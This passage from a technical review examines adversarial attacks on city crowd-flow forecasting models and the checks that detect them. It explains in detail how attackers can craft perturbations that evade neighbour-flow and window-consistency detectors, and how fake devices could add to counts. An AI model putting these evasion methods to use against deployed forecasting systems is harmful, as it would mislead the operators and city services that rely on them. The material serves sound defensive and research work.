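A fast vehicle can leave the block between two recorded positions if the tracker records them too far apart in time. Each cell is 1,000 metres wide, and a taxi travelling along a row of the grid at 60 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in two minutes. If the gap between positions is slightly longer than that, the taxi can land three cells away, and if the gap is three minutes, it always does. The recorded position of a passenger's phone can jump much further if the phone loses its signal in the metro. Widening the block to 7 by 7 would cover more of these movements but would also double the number of cells an arrival could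 have come from, from 24 to 48.

Trips that begin or end inside a cell do not break the rule that every arrival needs a departure, provided inflow is defined as Zhang and colleagues define it. A driver who starts a shift is not counted until they leave the cell, which adds a departure to that cell and an arrival to another. The rule fails if the data provider counts a device's first signal as an arrival. It also fails for services that record only where each journey starts and finishes. A bicycle hired in one cell and returned six cells away would produce an arrival with no matching departure nearby, and the arrival might fall in a later half-hour than the departure. A check that works on taxi traces may therefore be useless on hire records, even if both come as grids of inflow and outflow.

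A departure and its matching arrival can also be counted in different frames. If a taxi's last position in one cell is recorded at 8:59 and its first position in the next cell at 9:01, a provider that uses each position's own time will count the departure in one frame and the arrival in another. Using the same time for both counts avoids this.

The cap at 1,000 cannot make a genuine frame fail the neighbour-flow condition, but it can hide a violation. If any neighbour's outflow reaches the cap, that neighbour alone supplies 1,000 departures, enough to cover any capped inflow. If none does, capping leaves the departures unchanged and can only lower the arrivals. To see how a violation can be hidden, suppose an attacker changes the raw counts so that a cell has 1,400 arrivals while two neighbours record 550 departures each and the others record none. The raw frame has 300 arrivals too many,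 but capping reduces the arrivals to 1,000, which is below the 1,100 departures, so the frame passes.

The cap can also make a genuine frame fail the exact test. If 1,400 taxis leave one cell and 700 go to each of two neighbours, the capped frame contains 1,400 arrivals and only 1,000 departures. An operator who kept the raw counts can use them instead. Otherwise, the operator can read a capped value as "1,000 or more". Fulkerson's theorem allows this because it lets each row and column total lie within a range. He shows that a suitable table exists whenever one table meets the lower limits on the rows and the upper limits on the columns, and another meets the upper limits on the rows and the lower limits on the columns.

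The false rejection rate (FRR), the share of genuine inputs that the detector wrongly flags, has a limit of 0.5%. With a forecast every half-hour, that means at most about one false alarm every four days, which an operator can handle by looking at a camera or using the historical average for that half-hour. If the detector checks all six frames of each input, one odd frame causes six rejections in a row, so fewer than one odd frame in a thousand could account for the whole rate. Most of the false alarms probably come from quiet cells, where a single taxi can be enough to exceed the detector's limit.

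The simplest way to reduce false alarms further is to ignore small excesses, but an attacker could then hide an excess of that size in every cell. Ignoring up to three taxis per cell would allow as many as 3,072 unexplained arrivals across the grid. The exact test allows a tighter limit because it counts unexplained arrivals for the city as a whole. An operator could measure how many occur in ordinary frames and set the alarm slightly above that number, which would limit the attacker's total regardless of how many cells the attack changes.

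## Temporal consistency: the same observation cannot have two values

Window consistency applies across successive inputs, whereas the neighbour-flow condition and the movement table each apply to one frame at a time. Successive inputs overlap, so once a half-hour is over, its counts should be the same in all six inputs that contain them. Standard attacks break this rule because they compute new changes for every forecast. A change that pushes the 8:30 forecast in the attacker's direction may push the 9:00 forecast the other way, so the attack may raise a count in one input and lower the same count in the next.

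### Comparing each input with earlier ones

Ali and colleagues have the operator store the last h inputs, where h is the number of past frames in a window (five in most of their experiments). Write x_s(r) for the value of frame r in the input made at time s. The inconsistency score of the input at time t is

γ(t) = Σ | x_t(r) − x_{t−k}(r) |, added over k = 1, …, h and over every frame r that the two inputs share

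The detector flags the input if the score is above zero. A new input shares five frames with the input before it, four with the one before that, and so on. This gives 15 comparisons between frames, or 30,720 between individual values.

This invented example has one cell and windows of three frames. The attacker has a budget of 20 taxis and computes a new perturbation for each input. Nothing is stored when the first input arrives.

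| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 180 | 190 | 200 | 210 | 205 | |
| Input 1 | 200 | 170 | 220 | | | 0 |
| Input 2 | | 210 | 220 | 190 | | 40 |
| Input 3 | | | 180 | 230 | 225 | 120 |

Inputs 1 and 2 agree on frame 3 but differ by 40 on frame 2. Input 3 differs from each of them by 40 on frame 3, and from input 2 by 40 on frame 4. If the attacker had chosen 200, 170, 220, 190 and 225 as the frames arrived and never changed them, every score would have been zero.

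The threshold can be zero because two copies of one record should match exactly. Genuine data can still fail the check if the provider revises old counts, for instance when phones report late. An operator can avoid this by freezing each frame the first time the model uses it.

A positive score shows that two copies conflict but not which one is false. Suppose an attacker alters only the 9:00 input. If that input stays in memory, the genuine inputs from 9:30 to 11:30 will conflict with it, and the detector will flag five of them. The operator therefore has to remove rejected inputs from the comparison.

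### How much freedom the attacker keeps

One hundred successive windows of six frames contain 600 frame positions but only 105 different frames, because each window after the first adds one new frame. The table shows how many frame-sized perturbations an attacker can choose independently.

| Rule | 100 windows of 6 frames | N windows of L frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | N × L |
| One perturbation per timestamp | 105 | N + L − 1 |
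| The same perturbation throughout | 1 | 1 |

Window consistency requires only that each timestamp have a single perturbation. Ali and colleagues impose a much stricter constraint by adding the same perturbation, called a universal perturbation, to every frame. Their consistency check detected all the standard attacks but none of the attacks that used a universal perturbation.

For this to work, the perturbation has to be the same in every frame of a window and in every window. The paper's text describes it as constant for the whole dataset, but the pseudocode computes it from a single window. Rerunning that pseudocode for each forecast would give a different constant each time, and the perturbed data would fail the check.

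The attacker also gains control of the input gradually. If the attack starts at 9:00, the five older frames are already stored with their true values, so the attacker can change only the newest one. The attacker controls all six frames from 11:30. After the attack ends, the old false values have to remain in the input until they drop out of the window.

How much the rule limits an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. The table shows the largest possible shift in the forecast for a hypothetical forecaster that extends the latest trend, F = 1.5·x(t) − 0.5·x(t−1), when the attacker can change each count by up to 20 taxis.

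| Goal | New perturbation for each window | One per timestamp | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every forecast | +40 | +20 on average | +20 |
| Push every forecast off, in either direction | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Raise the 9:00 forecast only | +40 | +40 | +20, and the same at all other times |

If the perturbation can change with each window, the attacker can always raise the newest count and lower the older one, which shifts the forecast by 30 + 10 = 40. Under window consistency, a raised frame stays raised when it becomes the older one in the next input, so it adds 30 to one forecast and subtracts 10 from the next, a net gain of 20. An attacker who only wants errors, in either direction, can still get the full shift by alternating perturbations of +20 and −20 from frame to frame. An attacker targeting a single forecast can also get it by lowering the 8:30 frame and raising the 9:00 frame.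 In this example, window consistency weakens only a steady push in one direction, while requiring a constant perturbation also halves the shift in the other two cases.

### One perturbation per timestamp

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, build attacks with the freedom that the rule actually leaves. They choose one perturbation p(t) for each timestamp t, and every window takes its perturbation from that shared series:

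δ_n = ( p(n), p(n+1), …, p(n+L−1) ), with |p(t)| ≤ ε·|v(t)| for every variable

Here n is the first timestamp of the window, L is its length and v(t) is the true reading. The budget is proportional to the reading, so with the paper's usual ε of 0.1, a reading of 200 can change by up to 20, a reading of 10 by up to 1, and a reading of zero not at all.

Their algorithm starts with every p(t) at zero and repeats four steps, ten times in most experiments:

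1. Add the current p(t) to the readings and cut the series into windows.
2. For each window, compute the gradient of the forecast error with respect to every reading in it.
3. For each timestamp, add up the gradients from all the windows that contain it.
4. Move p(t) by 1% of the reading in the direction that raises the total error, and cut it back if it exceeds the 10% limit.

The direction in step 4 also depends on the gradients from earlier rounds. This technique, called momentum, keeps the search from changing direction too easily. Su and colleagues call the complete method MI-TGAM. Each round computes one gradient per window, which is about as much work as PGD.

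The attack loses strength in step 3. Suppose three windows contain the same reading and their gradients for it are +3, −1 and −1. Separate attacks would raise the reading in the first window and lower it in the other two. The gradients sum to +1, so the shared perturbation raises the reading in all three windows, and this reduces the error in two of them.

Su and colleagues tested the method on electricity transformer data (ETT), electricity consumption and road occupancy (Traffic). They trained four forecasters with different designs on 70% of each dataset and attacked them on the last 20%. Each forecaster takes 96 steps as input and predicts the next 96, so the same observation can appear in 96 windows. For comparison, they adapted eight older attacks to the rule. They computed each attack's separate perturbations as usual, then picked one of the conflicting values at random for each timestamp.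 The table gives the mean squared error under white-box attack, averaged over the four forecasters.

| Dataset | Error without attack | Increase from MI-TGAM | Increase from best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 0.408 | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| Electricity | 0.204 | 25.7% | 8.4% |
| Traffic | 0.570 | 9.5% | 3.1% |

The results vary widely around these averages. MI-TGAM raised the error of the forecaster SegRNN by 4.0% on Traffic and that of iTransformer by 55.6% on electricity consumption. Some adapted attacks improved SegRNN's forecasts on Traffic, in one case by 3.8%.

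They then dropped the rule for the older attacks in one setting, where TimesNet forecasts the Traffic data. ATSG and ADJM in the table are attacks designed for time series.

| Attack | Error increase without the rule | Error increase with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| ADJM | 105.3% | 1.2% |
| ATSG | 103.7% | 3.2% |
| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| MI-TGAM | 15.5% | 15.5% |

The best attack without the rule was about seven times as damaging as the best attack with it. Most of the collapse in the upper rows comes from the random picking, which destroys any pattern in the perturbation. MI-TGAM is a fairer measure of what a consistent attacker can do, though a better algorithm might do more damage.

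PGD's figures are probably too low. The attack starts from a random point within the limits and takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it can't move an entry from one limit to the other. An entry pushed steadily in one direction would end, on average, at three-quarters of its limit.

The advantage of ignoring the rule disappeared when the attacker had no access to the model. Su and colleagues applied the perturbations computed on TimesNet to the other three forecasters. ADJM had doubled TimesNet's error, but it lowered the other forecasters' error by an average of only 0.9%, while MI-TGAM raised it by just 0.9%. The perturbations from MI-TGAM looked alike whichever forecaster it used, which suggests that adding gradients over many windows removes quirks of a single model.

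In a test on ETT with window lengths from 48 to 120 steps, longer windows weakened all the attacks. Su and colleagues attribute this to the extra context the forecaster receives. But under the consistency rule, a longer window also requires each perturbation to work across more forecasts, and their test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### A live attacker cannot see tomorrow

MI-TGAM satisfies window consistency, but an attacker could not run it on a live feed. To set p(t), it sums gradients from every window that contains t, including the one that starts at t. That window contains readings up to t+95, and computing its forecast error requires the true values up to t+191. With hourly data, the attacker would need to know almost eight days of future readings. The results therefore apply to an attacker who alters archived data, and a live attacker with the same budget should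 have less effect.

A live attack has to be causal, meaning that each perturbation depends only on data the attacker has already seen. For someone who intercepts a feed and can read each frame before passing it on, the condition is

p(t) = g( x(1), …, x(t) )

where g is the attacker's method. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, use a stricter version for attackers who act in the physical world and need d time steps to react:

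p(t) = g( x(1), …, x(t−d−1) )

They describe a trade-off between observing and acting. An attacker who acts at the start can alter all of the data but has seen none of it. Waiting lets the attacker see more but leaves less to alter, until nothing is left by the end.

Gong and colleagues experimented with one-second recordings of spoken commands such as "stop" and "go". The attacker plays five bursts of noise, each a hundredth of a second long, and must decide when to play them while the person is still speaking. The researchers first computed good timings from the whole recording, then trained a network to predict those timings from the part heard so far. The live attack changed the recognised word in up to 43.5% of cases, compared with 90.5% when the attacker had the whole recording.

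Only a small part of that gap seems to come from not knowing the future. The live network's bursts missed the computed timings by an average of 0.114 seconds, and its predictions still missed by 0.109 seconds when it had the full recording. Most of the error came from imperfect imitation, so a better network might close much of the gap. Traffic also follows daily and weekly patterns, which should make the next few frames easier to predict than the rest of a spoken word.

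Another solution is to prepare the perturbation in advance. Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, did this for trading programs that read 25 minutes of share prices. They computed one perturbation from 120 samples taken over three trading days and applied it to prices from the following six weeks, where it could still mislead the programs. This method is causal but does not guarantee window consistency. The perturbation has a separate entry for each of the 25 minutes, so when the window moves forward by one minute, the price at 10:15, for example, gets a different entry. Their test samples were separate windows, so this conflict did not matter in their tests.

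A repeating sequence can satisfy both conditions. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a classifier that reads 16 video frames at a time. The attacker cannot tell where each group of 16 begins, and a perturbation computed for the wrong starting point loses much of its effect. The researchers therefore trained a looping sequence of 16 perturbations that works from any starting point. It caused misclassification rates of over 80% for the targeted activities. A single perturbation repeated in every frame worked on some videos but not on others.

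On a city grid, a loop of six perturbations would give an attacker six free choices, more than the 1 but fewer than the 105 in the earlier count. A loop of 48, one for each half-hour of the day, could push the morning and evening peaks in different directions. The loop would still pass the consistency check because each frame would have only one value.

An attacker limited to a few interventions must also choose when to make them. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) models an attacker who decides irrevocably at each point whether to attack, and who must make k successful attacks among n data points, with k much smaller than n. In forecasting, a single altered frame has a longer effect because it remains in the window for the next five forecasts.

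*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) applies selective timing to forecasts of household electricity use. The attacker keeps a limited buffer of recent data and attacks at fewer than 10% of time steps. At those steps, the forecast error was up to 2.42 times as large as under an attack that ignored timing.

That ratio probably overstates the benefit of good timing. The method attacks when the model's prediction interval, the range predicted to contain the next value, is unusually wide. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues interpret a wide interval as high confidence, but it normally indicates low confidence. The attack may therefore be picking moments when the forecast would have been poor anyway, and their results tables do not give the unattacked error for those moments. The method also leaves the input unaltered between attacks. Unless the altered readings remain in the buffer,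 the next window restores their true values, and comparing it with the previous input would expose the attack.

### What the check cannot detect

A false sensor reading, like a replay swapped in on arrival, has the same value in every later input, so its score is zero. The same is true of a feed that was false at its source. Nehemya and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. One intercepts prices on their way from a broker to a single trading program, and the other is a broker who sends false prices to everyone. A trader could expose the interception by asking the broker for the original prices, but a dishonest broker's records would match the false ones.

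The check can detect tampering between storage and the model, but how much it detects depends on what the operator stores. Ali and colleagues store the inputs that the model received. If an attacker has already altered those inputs, the detector compares one altered copy with another, so a constant perturbation always passes. If the operator instead kept a protected copy of each frame as it arrived and compared the model's input with that copy, the check would detect any later change, even one applied consistently.

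| Where the attacker alters the data | Check against earlier model inputs | Check against a protected copy made on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| At the sensor, or anywhere before arrival | Passes | Passes |
| After arrival, with a new perturbation for each window | Detected | Detected |
| After arrival, with one perturbation per timestamp | Passes | Detected |
| After arrival, with write access to the stored copies too | Passes | Passes |

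The protected copy needs little storage, since TaxiBJ has only 2,048 numbers per half-hour. A digital signature on each frame would let the model's software verify it without a second database. But an attacker who can replace the stored copies, or who holds the signing key, can make false data pass these checks. The sensors and the link that carries their readings need separate protection, because comparing copies cannot reveal an error that all of them share.

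## Building attacks that satisfy the constraints

Standard attacks fail the neighbour-flow and window-consistency checks because they search for perturbations without enforcing either rule. An attacker who knows a rule can penalize violations in the objective, move the input back to the nearest valid input after each step, construct the perturbation so that it cannot break the rule, or run a standard attack and repair the result.

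### Four methods on one example

Suppose that taxis can reach cell A only from cell D. A has 200 arrivals and D has 210 departures, and the rule is that A's arrivals, a, cannot exceed D's departures, d. The model forecasts A's next inflow as

F = a − 0.5d + 105

which gives 200 taxis. The attacker wants the highest possible forecast and can change each count by up to 20. Ignoring the rule, the attacker would raise a to 220 and lower d to 190, for a forecast of 230. The best valid choice is 220 for both, for a forecast of 215.

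| Method | Arrivals at A | Departures from D | Forecast | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 200 | 210 | 200 | Yes |
| Attack that ignores the rule | 220 | 190 | 230 | No |
| Penalty, after 4 steps | 220 | 226 | 212 | Yes |
| Projection, after 8 steps | 220 | 220 | 215 | Yes |
| Construction | 220 | 230 | 210 | Yes |
| Repair afterwards | 205 | 205 | 207.5 | Yes |

With a penalty, the attacker maximises F − λ·max(0, a − d), where the weight λ is the amount subtracted for each arrival that has no departure. The attack in the table uses λ = 0.75 and moves each count by 8 taxis per step, following the sign of the gradient. The right weight depends on the model. Here, if λ were below 0.5, the penalty would be smaller than the attacker's gain from lowering d, and the search would end at the invalid counts of 220 and 190.

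In the projection row, each step raises a by 8 and lowers d by 4, in proportion to the gradient, and then moves to the nearest valid input. PGD's usual steps would change both counts by 8 and get stuck at 205 arrivals and 205 departures, where the projection undoes every step. Finding the nearest valid input is easy for one linear rule but can be hard for many non-linear ones. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) approximates it by alternating a few PGD steps with a few steps of a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic data. Each diffusion step also moves the result closer to satisfying the rules.

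The attacker can construct a valid perturbation by choosing only the number of extra arrivals at A and adding the same number of departures from D. Every perturbation built this way satisfies the rule, but D's ten spare departures go unused, so the forecast reaches 210 instead of 215.

The repair row shows the result of moving the invalid attack to the nearest valid input. This loses half of the possible gain because the repair does not depend on the model. A cruder repair, which cuts A's arrivals to match D's 190 departures, would return the forecast to exactly 200.

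Some researchers discard invalid results instead of repairing or preventing violations. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this on loan records in *FraudBench*. Filtering the results of an attack that ignored the rules left an average of 3.7 successful attacks. With the same budget, an average of 2,832.3 succeeded when the attack itself restored validity and could not alter fields outside the borrower's control. Filtering measures how often an attack obeys the rules by chance, which is rare when a record has to satisfy an exact formula. On a crowd grid, more attacks would pass by chance because the neighbour-flow condition is an inequality with plenty of slack, but we would still learn little about an attacker who knows the rule.

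### Constrained PGD

Simonetto and colleagues combined a penalty with repair in their 2021 attack on classifiers, constrained PGD. They first translate each rule into a penalty that is zero when the input obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| p is at most q | max(0, p − q) |
| p equals q | The absolute difference between p and q |
| p is one of several listed values | The distance from p to the nearest of them |
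| Two rules must both hold | The sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules must hold | The smaller of their penalties |

Each step then follows the gradient of the loss minus the total penalty:

x_new = clip( R( x + α · sign( gradient of ( loss − total penalty ) ) ) )

The gradient includes only convex penalties, for which moving downhill always leads towards the lowest point. The repair function R handles the other rules by changing the entries directly, for example by recomputing the monthly instalment on a loan record. On a crowd grid, the neighbour-flow condition would add two rules per cell, or 12,288 for a window of six frames, but all are linear, so their penalties are convex.

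Simonetto and colleagues had first tried repairing PGD's results with a commercial solver, which searched for a valid input close to the attacked one. They compared both methods with MoEvA2, their own genetic search, which needs no gradients. It keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and selects those that fool the classifier with small changes and few violations. The table gives the percentage of records for which each attack found a valid input, fooled the classifier, or did both at once.

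| Attack | Loans: valid | Loans: fooled | Loans: both | Botnet traffic: valid | Botnet traffic: fooled | Botnet traffic: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, then solver | 2.43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the botnet data, PGD fooled the classifier every time. The solver then repaired every record to make it valid, but the repaired records no longer fooled the classifier. Constrained PGD also found no valid attacks. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this failure to the dataset's 360 relations between features, which pull the gradient in different and sometimes opposite directions. MoEvA2 succeeded on every record, so valid attacks did exist.

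In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) investigated why the gradient method was weak. They suspected that it shrank its steps on a fixed schedule, did not adjust to its progress, did not check the rules between steps and always started from the original record. The suspicion about checking the rules is odd, because the 2021 formula repairs the input at every step. The 2024 version halves its step only when progress stalls, adds momentum, repairs the input after every step and also tries a random starting point.

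Across four datasets and five model designs, the new attack succeeded on 6,597 records where every earlier gradient attack tested had failed. The old version had succeeded on 132 in total. One loan classifier's accuracy stayed at 68.3% under the old attack but fell to 0.2% under the new one. On botnet traffic, the new attack had no effect on any of the five models, while the genetic search reduced one model's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. Two other models withstood much longer genetic searches. They may be robust to valid attacks, or a better search may defeat them.

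### The consistent-valid attack, step by step

Ali and colleagues chose construction for crowd grids. Their consistent-valid attack searches over inflow changes and derives the outflow changes from them, so that every added arrival comes with a departure nearby. The printed algorithm works as follows:

1. Set the inflow change to zero in every cell, and give each cell a weight of −5 for each of its 24 neighbours.
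2. Convert each cell's weights into shares that add up to 1.
3. Split the cell's inflow change among its neighbours according to the shares. Each part becomes a change in that neighbour's outflow.
4. For each cell, add up the parts that it has received from all its neighbours. The sum is its outflow change.
5. Add the same inflow and outflow changes to every frame in the window, and run the model.
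6. Move each inflow change and each weight by 5ε/N in the direction that brings the forecast closer to the target, where N is the number of steps. Cut back any inflow change that exceeds ε.
7. Repeat from step 2 until N steps are complete. Most of the experiments use 500.

Write s(v, u) for the share of cell v's inflow change that goes to neighbour u. Steps 2 to 4 are then

s(v, u) = σ(W(v, u)) / Σ σ(W(v, k)), added over the cells k in N(v)

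δ_out(u) = Σ s(v, u) · δ_in(v), added over the cells v in N(u)

Here W(v, u) is the weight, and σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) turns it into a positive number.

Three cells, A, B and C, lie in a row. Taxis can move up to two cells, so each cell is a neighbour of the other two. In the true half-hour, 12 taxis went from A to B, 8 from A to C, 10 from B to A and 10 from C to A. All weights are still equal, so each inflow change splits in half.

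| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True inflow | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| True outflow | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| **Non-negative attack:** inflow change | +6 | +4 | 0 |
| Outflow change | +2 | +3 | +5 |
| Attacked inflow | 26 | 16 | 8 |
| Attacked outflow | 22 | 13 | 15 |
| **Signed attack:** inflow change | +6 | −4 | 0 |
| Outflow change | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Attacked inflow | 26 | 8 | 8 |
| Attacked outflow | 18 | 13 | 11 |

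In the non-negative attack, A's six extra arrivals add three departures each to B and C, and B's four extra arrivals add two each to A and C. A now has 26 arrivals and its neighbours have 13 + 15 = 28 departures, so A satisfies the rule. In the signed attack, A also has 26 arrivals, but its neighbours have only 13 + 11 = 24 departures, so the frame breaks the rule. A's 18 departures also exceed the 16 arrivals in B and C.

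### Why only non-negative changes are safe

Suppose that the true frame satisfies the neighbour-flow condition and that no inflow change is negative. Shares are never negative, so no outflow change is negative either. Consider any cell v. Each neighbour u gains at least the departures assigned to it from v, so

Σ δ_out(u) ≥ Σ s(v, u) · δ_in(v) = δ_in(v), with both sums over the cells u in N(v)

The outflow around v therefore rises by at least as much as v's inflow, and the first half of the condition still holds. For the second half, no share exceeds 1, so

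δ_out(u) = Σ s(v, u) · δ_in(v) ≤ Σ δ_in(v), with both sums over the cells v in N(u)

A cell's outflow cannot rise by more than the inflow around it, which completes the proof.

The attack also passes the stricter test, which uses a table of movements. Each product s(v, u) · δ_in(v) acts as a number of extra taxis going from u to v. Adding these to the true table gives a table for the attacked frame with no negative entries.

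A negative change may remove movements that never took place. In the example, all 12 taxis that entered B came from A. When the attacker removes four of B's arrivals, the equal split removes two departures from C, which had sent no taxis to B, so the table of movements would need an entry of −2. On larger grids, the altered flows usually still pass the neighbour-flow check, but the proof no longer applies. The printed algorithm allows inflow changes between −ε and +ε, so its digital version has no guarantee of validity.

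Even the non-negative version needs care. For cells at the edge of the grid, the paper's formulas don't specify where the missing neighbours' share of the departures goes. The formula for numbering the 24 shares uses two of them twice and omits two others, probably because of a typing error. Rounding is a bigger problem. If an attacker adds 10 arrivals to one cell and changes nothing else, an equal split gives each of the 24 neighbours 0.42 departures, which rounding to whole taxis reduces to zero.

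The algorithm does not keep the attacked values between 0 and 1, so a cell already at the cap can end up with a value no genuine input contains. Because the perturbation is the same in every frame, imbalances also accumulate. In the non-negative example, C sends out five extra taxis every half-hour and receives no extra arrivals. Over a day, it would lose 240 taxis, which an operator who keeps a running total could notice.

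### The results on TaxiBJ

Ali and colleagues attacked their three types of model with budgets from 0.01 to 0.1. They compared the consistent-valid attack with FGSM, PGD and iterative FGSM, which takes many steps of ε/N instead of one step of ε. They tested the standard attacks first without accounting for the checks, then with a single perturbation for all frames and a penalty for breaking the neighbour-flow condition. The table gives the false acceptance rate (FAR) with a false rejection rate of at most 0.5%.

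| Attack | FAR when the standard attacks ignore the checks | FAR when they adapt |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0% | Falls to 0% on TGCN and STResnet at ε = 0.1 |
| Iterative FGSM and PGD | 0% | About 80% to 100% |
| Consistent-valid attack | Above 99.7% | Above 99.7% |

The detector flagged fewer than 0.3% of the consistent-valid inputs, below the 0.5% of genuine inputs it may flag. This high pass rate is an empirical result, not a guarantee, because the changes could be negative. It is probably due in large part to the loose neighbour-flow condition.

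Ali and colleagues again blame FGSM's single large step, but there is also a simpler explanation. If the attack starts from a genuine input that obeys the rule, the penalty and its gradient are both zero, whatever the penalty's weight. FGSM takes its only step from that input, so the penalty has no effect on the step. Small steps can still satisfy the rule because it allows some slack, but a step of 100 taxis per entry often exceeds that slack.

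Without input checks, PGD generally brought the forecasts closest to the attacker's target, and the consistent-valid attack was the weakest of the four. When the standard attacks had to adapt to input checks, the consistent-valid attack clearly did better than PGD on TGCN. On STResnet at ε = 0.1, both reached an adversarial loss of about 100, while the two versions of FGSM remained as high as 145. A lower loss means a stronger attack here, despite the paper's contradictory definition. The consistent-valid attack ranked higher in the second comparison because the other attacks became weaker, since its own algorithm was unchanged.

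The models' ranking also changed. STResnet was the most vulnerable when the attacks ignored the checks, but it did at least as well as the MLP against the adapted attacks. TGCN was the most robust. Zeng and colleagues similarly found that how they enforced the rules could change which fraud detector looked safest.

Greater depth did not consistently make models more robust. The MLP was more robust with ten layers than with three or five, whereas STResnet was most robust with a single residual block. Models given a longer history were usually slightly harder to attack, which Ali and colleagues link to those models' lower accuracy on ordinary data.

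The attacks also had limits unrelated to the rules. In another test, Ali and colleagues turned off the detector and set ε to 1, so that PGD could change any input value to any other. They then used PGD to search for inputs that would make the models forecast two chosen maps of the city. None of the three models reproduced either map, and the MLP gave similar forecasts for both. Ali and colleagues conclude that the models cannot produce some outputs because the frames in TaxiBJ resemble each other closely. PGD may also have missed inputs that would have worked. In either case, some of the loss remaining after a valid attack comes from targets that PGD could not reach even without the rules.

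### A penalty weight of ten billion

Ali and colleagues also tested an attacker who penalises violations of both checks while still choosing a separate perturbation for each frame. With a penalty weight of 10^10, the attack did not considerably change the forecasts, so they left its results out of the paper. They attribute the failure to the strictness of the checks, which leads to contradictory gradient updates.

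Contradictory gradients can keep the search from finding an attack even when one exists. In the two-cell example, with any penalty weight above 1, the first step moves from 200 arrivals and 210 departures to 208 and 202, which breaks the rule. The penalty then outweighs the forecast in both gradients, so the next step returns to 200 and 210. The search alternates between these two points forever and never finds the valid attack at 220 and 220. A weight of 1.1 fails in the same way as a weight of ten billion, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient.

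Such a large weight can also eliminate the forecast's effect on the gradient. Neural network software normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are 1,024 apart near ten billion. If a violated rule contributes ten billion to a gradient and the forecast contributes less than 512, the sum rounds to ten billion.

The penalty method failed to find a useful attack that satisfied the constraints, although one existed. The consistent-valid attack passed the same two checks on nearly every input and still changed the forecasts. There is some evidence that the defence is strong, since at first the attacker can change only the newest frame without failing the consistency check. But a good optimiser should at least use that frame, and the attacker's control grows with each forecast.

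In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) describe a more careful way to set the weights, the augmented Lagrangian method. For each rule, it adds two terms to the objective: a multiplier times the violation, and half a weight times the violation squared. After each step, the multiplier rises if the input breaks the rule and can fall if the input satisfies it with room to spare. In the two-cell example, the multiplier should settle at 0.5, the value at which the attacker no longer gains by lowering D's departures.

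Because the Lagrange multipliers supply most of the penalty for breaking a rule, the penalty weights can stay moderate. They start at 1 and grow only for rules that the input still breaks, up to a cap such as 10,000, which is a millionth of the weight that Ali and colleagues used.

Nishad and colleagues also look for a single perturbation that works on many inputs. On sensor data from a water-treatment plant, their perturbation fooled the classifier on 49.6% of unseen records while satisfying a rule they had learned from the data. An older method that projects onto linear rules reached 10.7%. Their success rate rose to 91.2% with a separate perturbation for each record, so sharing one perturbation lowers the success rate even with a better optimiser. Running their method on TaxiBJ with one perturbation per timestamp would test the two checks more fairly than the weight of ten billion did.

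### Was the comparison fair?

In the abstract of their 2024 journal version, Ali and colleagues claim that their attack "considerably outperforms" the adapted standard attacks. The preprint's algorithm leaves some doubt about how equal the conditions of that comparison were. The preprint's text describes cutting the whole perturbation back to the ε limit, but the printed steps do this only for inflow. Each cell's outflow change is a sum of shares of its 24 neighbours' inflow changes, so it could reach 24ε if every neighbour assigned its full change to that cell.

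The algorithm's step size prevents this. A weight moves by at most 5ε/N per step, or 5ε over the whole attack. At ε = 0.1, the weights stay between −5.5 and −4.5, and each neighbour's share stays between 1.6% and 10.5%, compared with 4.2% for an equal split. A cell's outflow can therefore change by at most about 2.5ε, or 250 taxis instead of 100. At ε = 0.01, the maximum is 1.1ε.

This also means the attack learns very little about where to put the extra departures. Each outflow change stays fairly close to the average inflow change in the surrounding cells, while a standard attack can set all 1,024 outflow changes freely. The missing limit helps the consistent-valid attack in some cells, but the construction restricts it across the whole grid. Ali and colleagues could check the overall effect by reporting the largest outflow change or repeating the test with the same limit on both tables.

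Step size and penalty weight probably matter more. Ali and colleagues report that their consistent-valid attack also lowers the loss faster than iterative FGSM and PGD. But its steps are five times as large as those of iterative FGSM, so it can reach the limit in 100 steps, while iterative FGSM needs all 500. The adapted standard attacks also used a weight of ten billion for the neighbour-flow penalty, which may explain some of their weakness. A moderate weight could narrow the gap.

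## What an attacker can physically change

The consistent-valid attack assumes that the attacker can write to all 1,024 cells at once. An attacker without access to the data feed faces further limits, independent of ε, on the sign of each change, where they can act, how many devices or sensors they control, and what they know.

| Attacker | Sign | Place | Number | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
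| Moves real phones or vehicles | Can only raise counts | Streets the devices can reach | Devices, accounts and people to carry them | Public maps, unless the model leaks |
| Runs fake devices in software | Can only raise counts | Anywhere the service accepts reports from | Accounts the service accepts | The same |
| Controls some sensors | Either direction | Those sensors only | A few sensors | Those sensors' readings, perhaps others |
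| Writes to the data feed | Either direction | Every entry | No limit | Every reading so far |

An attacker who can only add devices can raise measured vehicle counts but not lower them. The attacker can still fake a traffic jam, because adding slow-moving phones lowers the measured average speed on a road.

### Adding devices to a city

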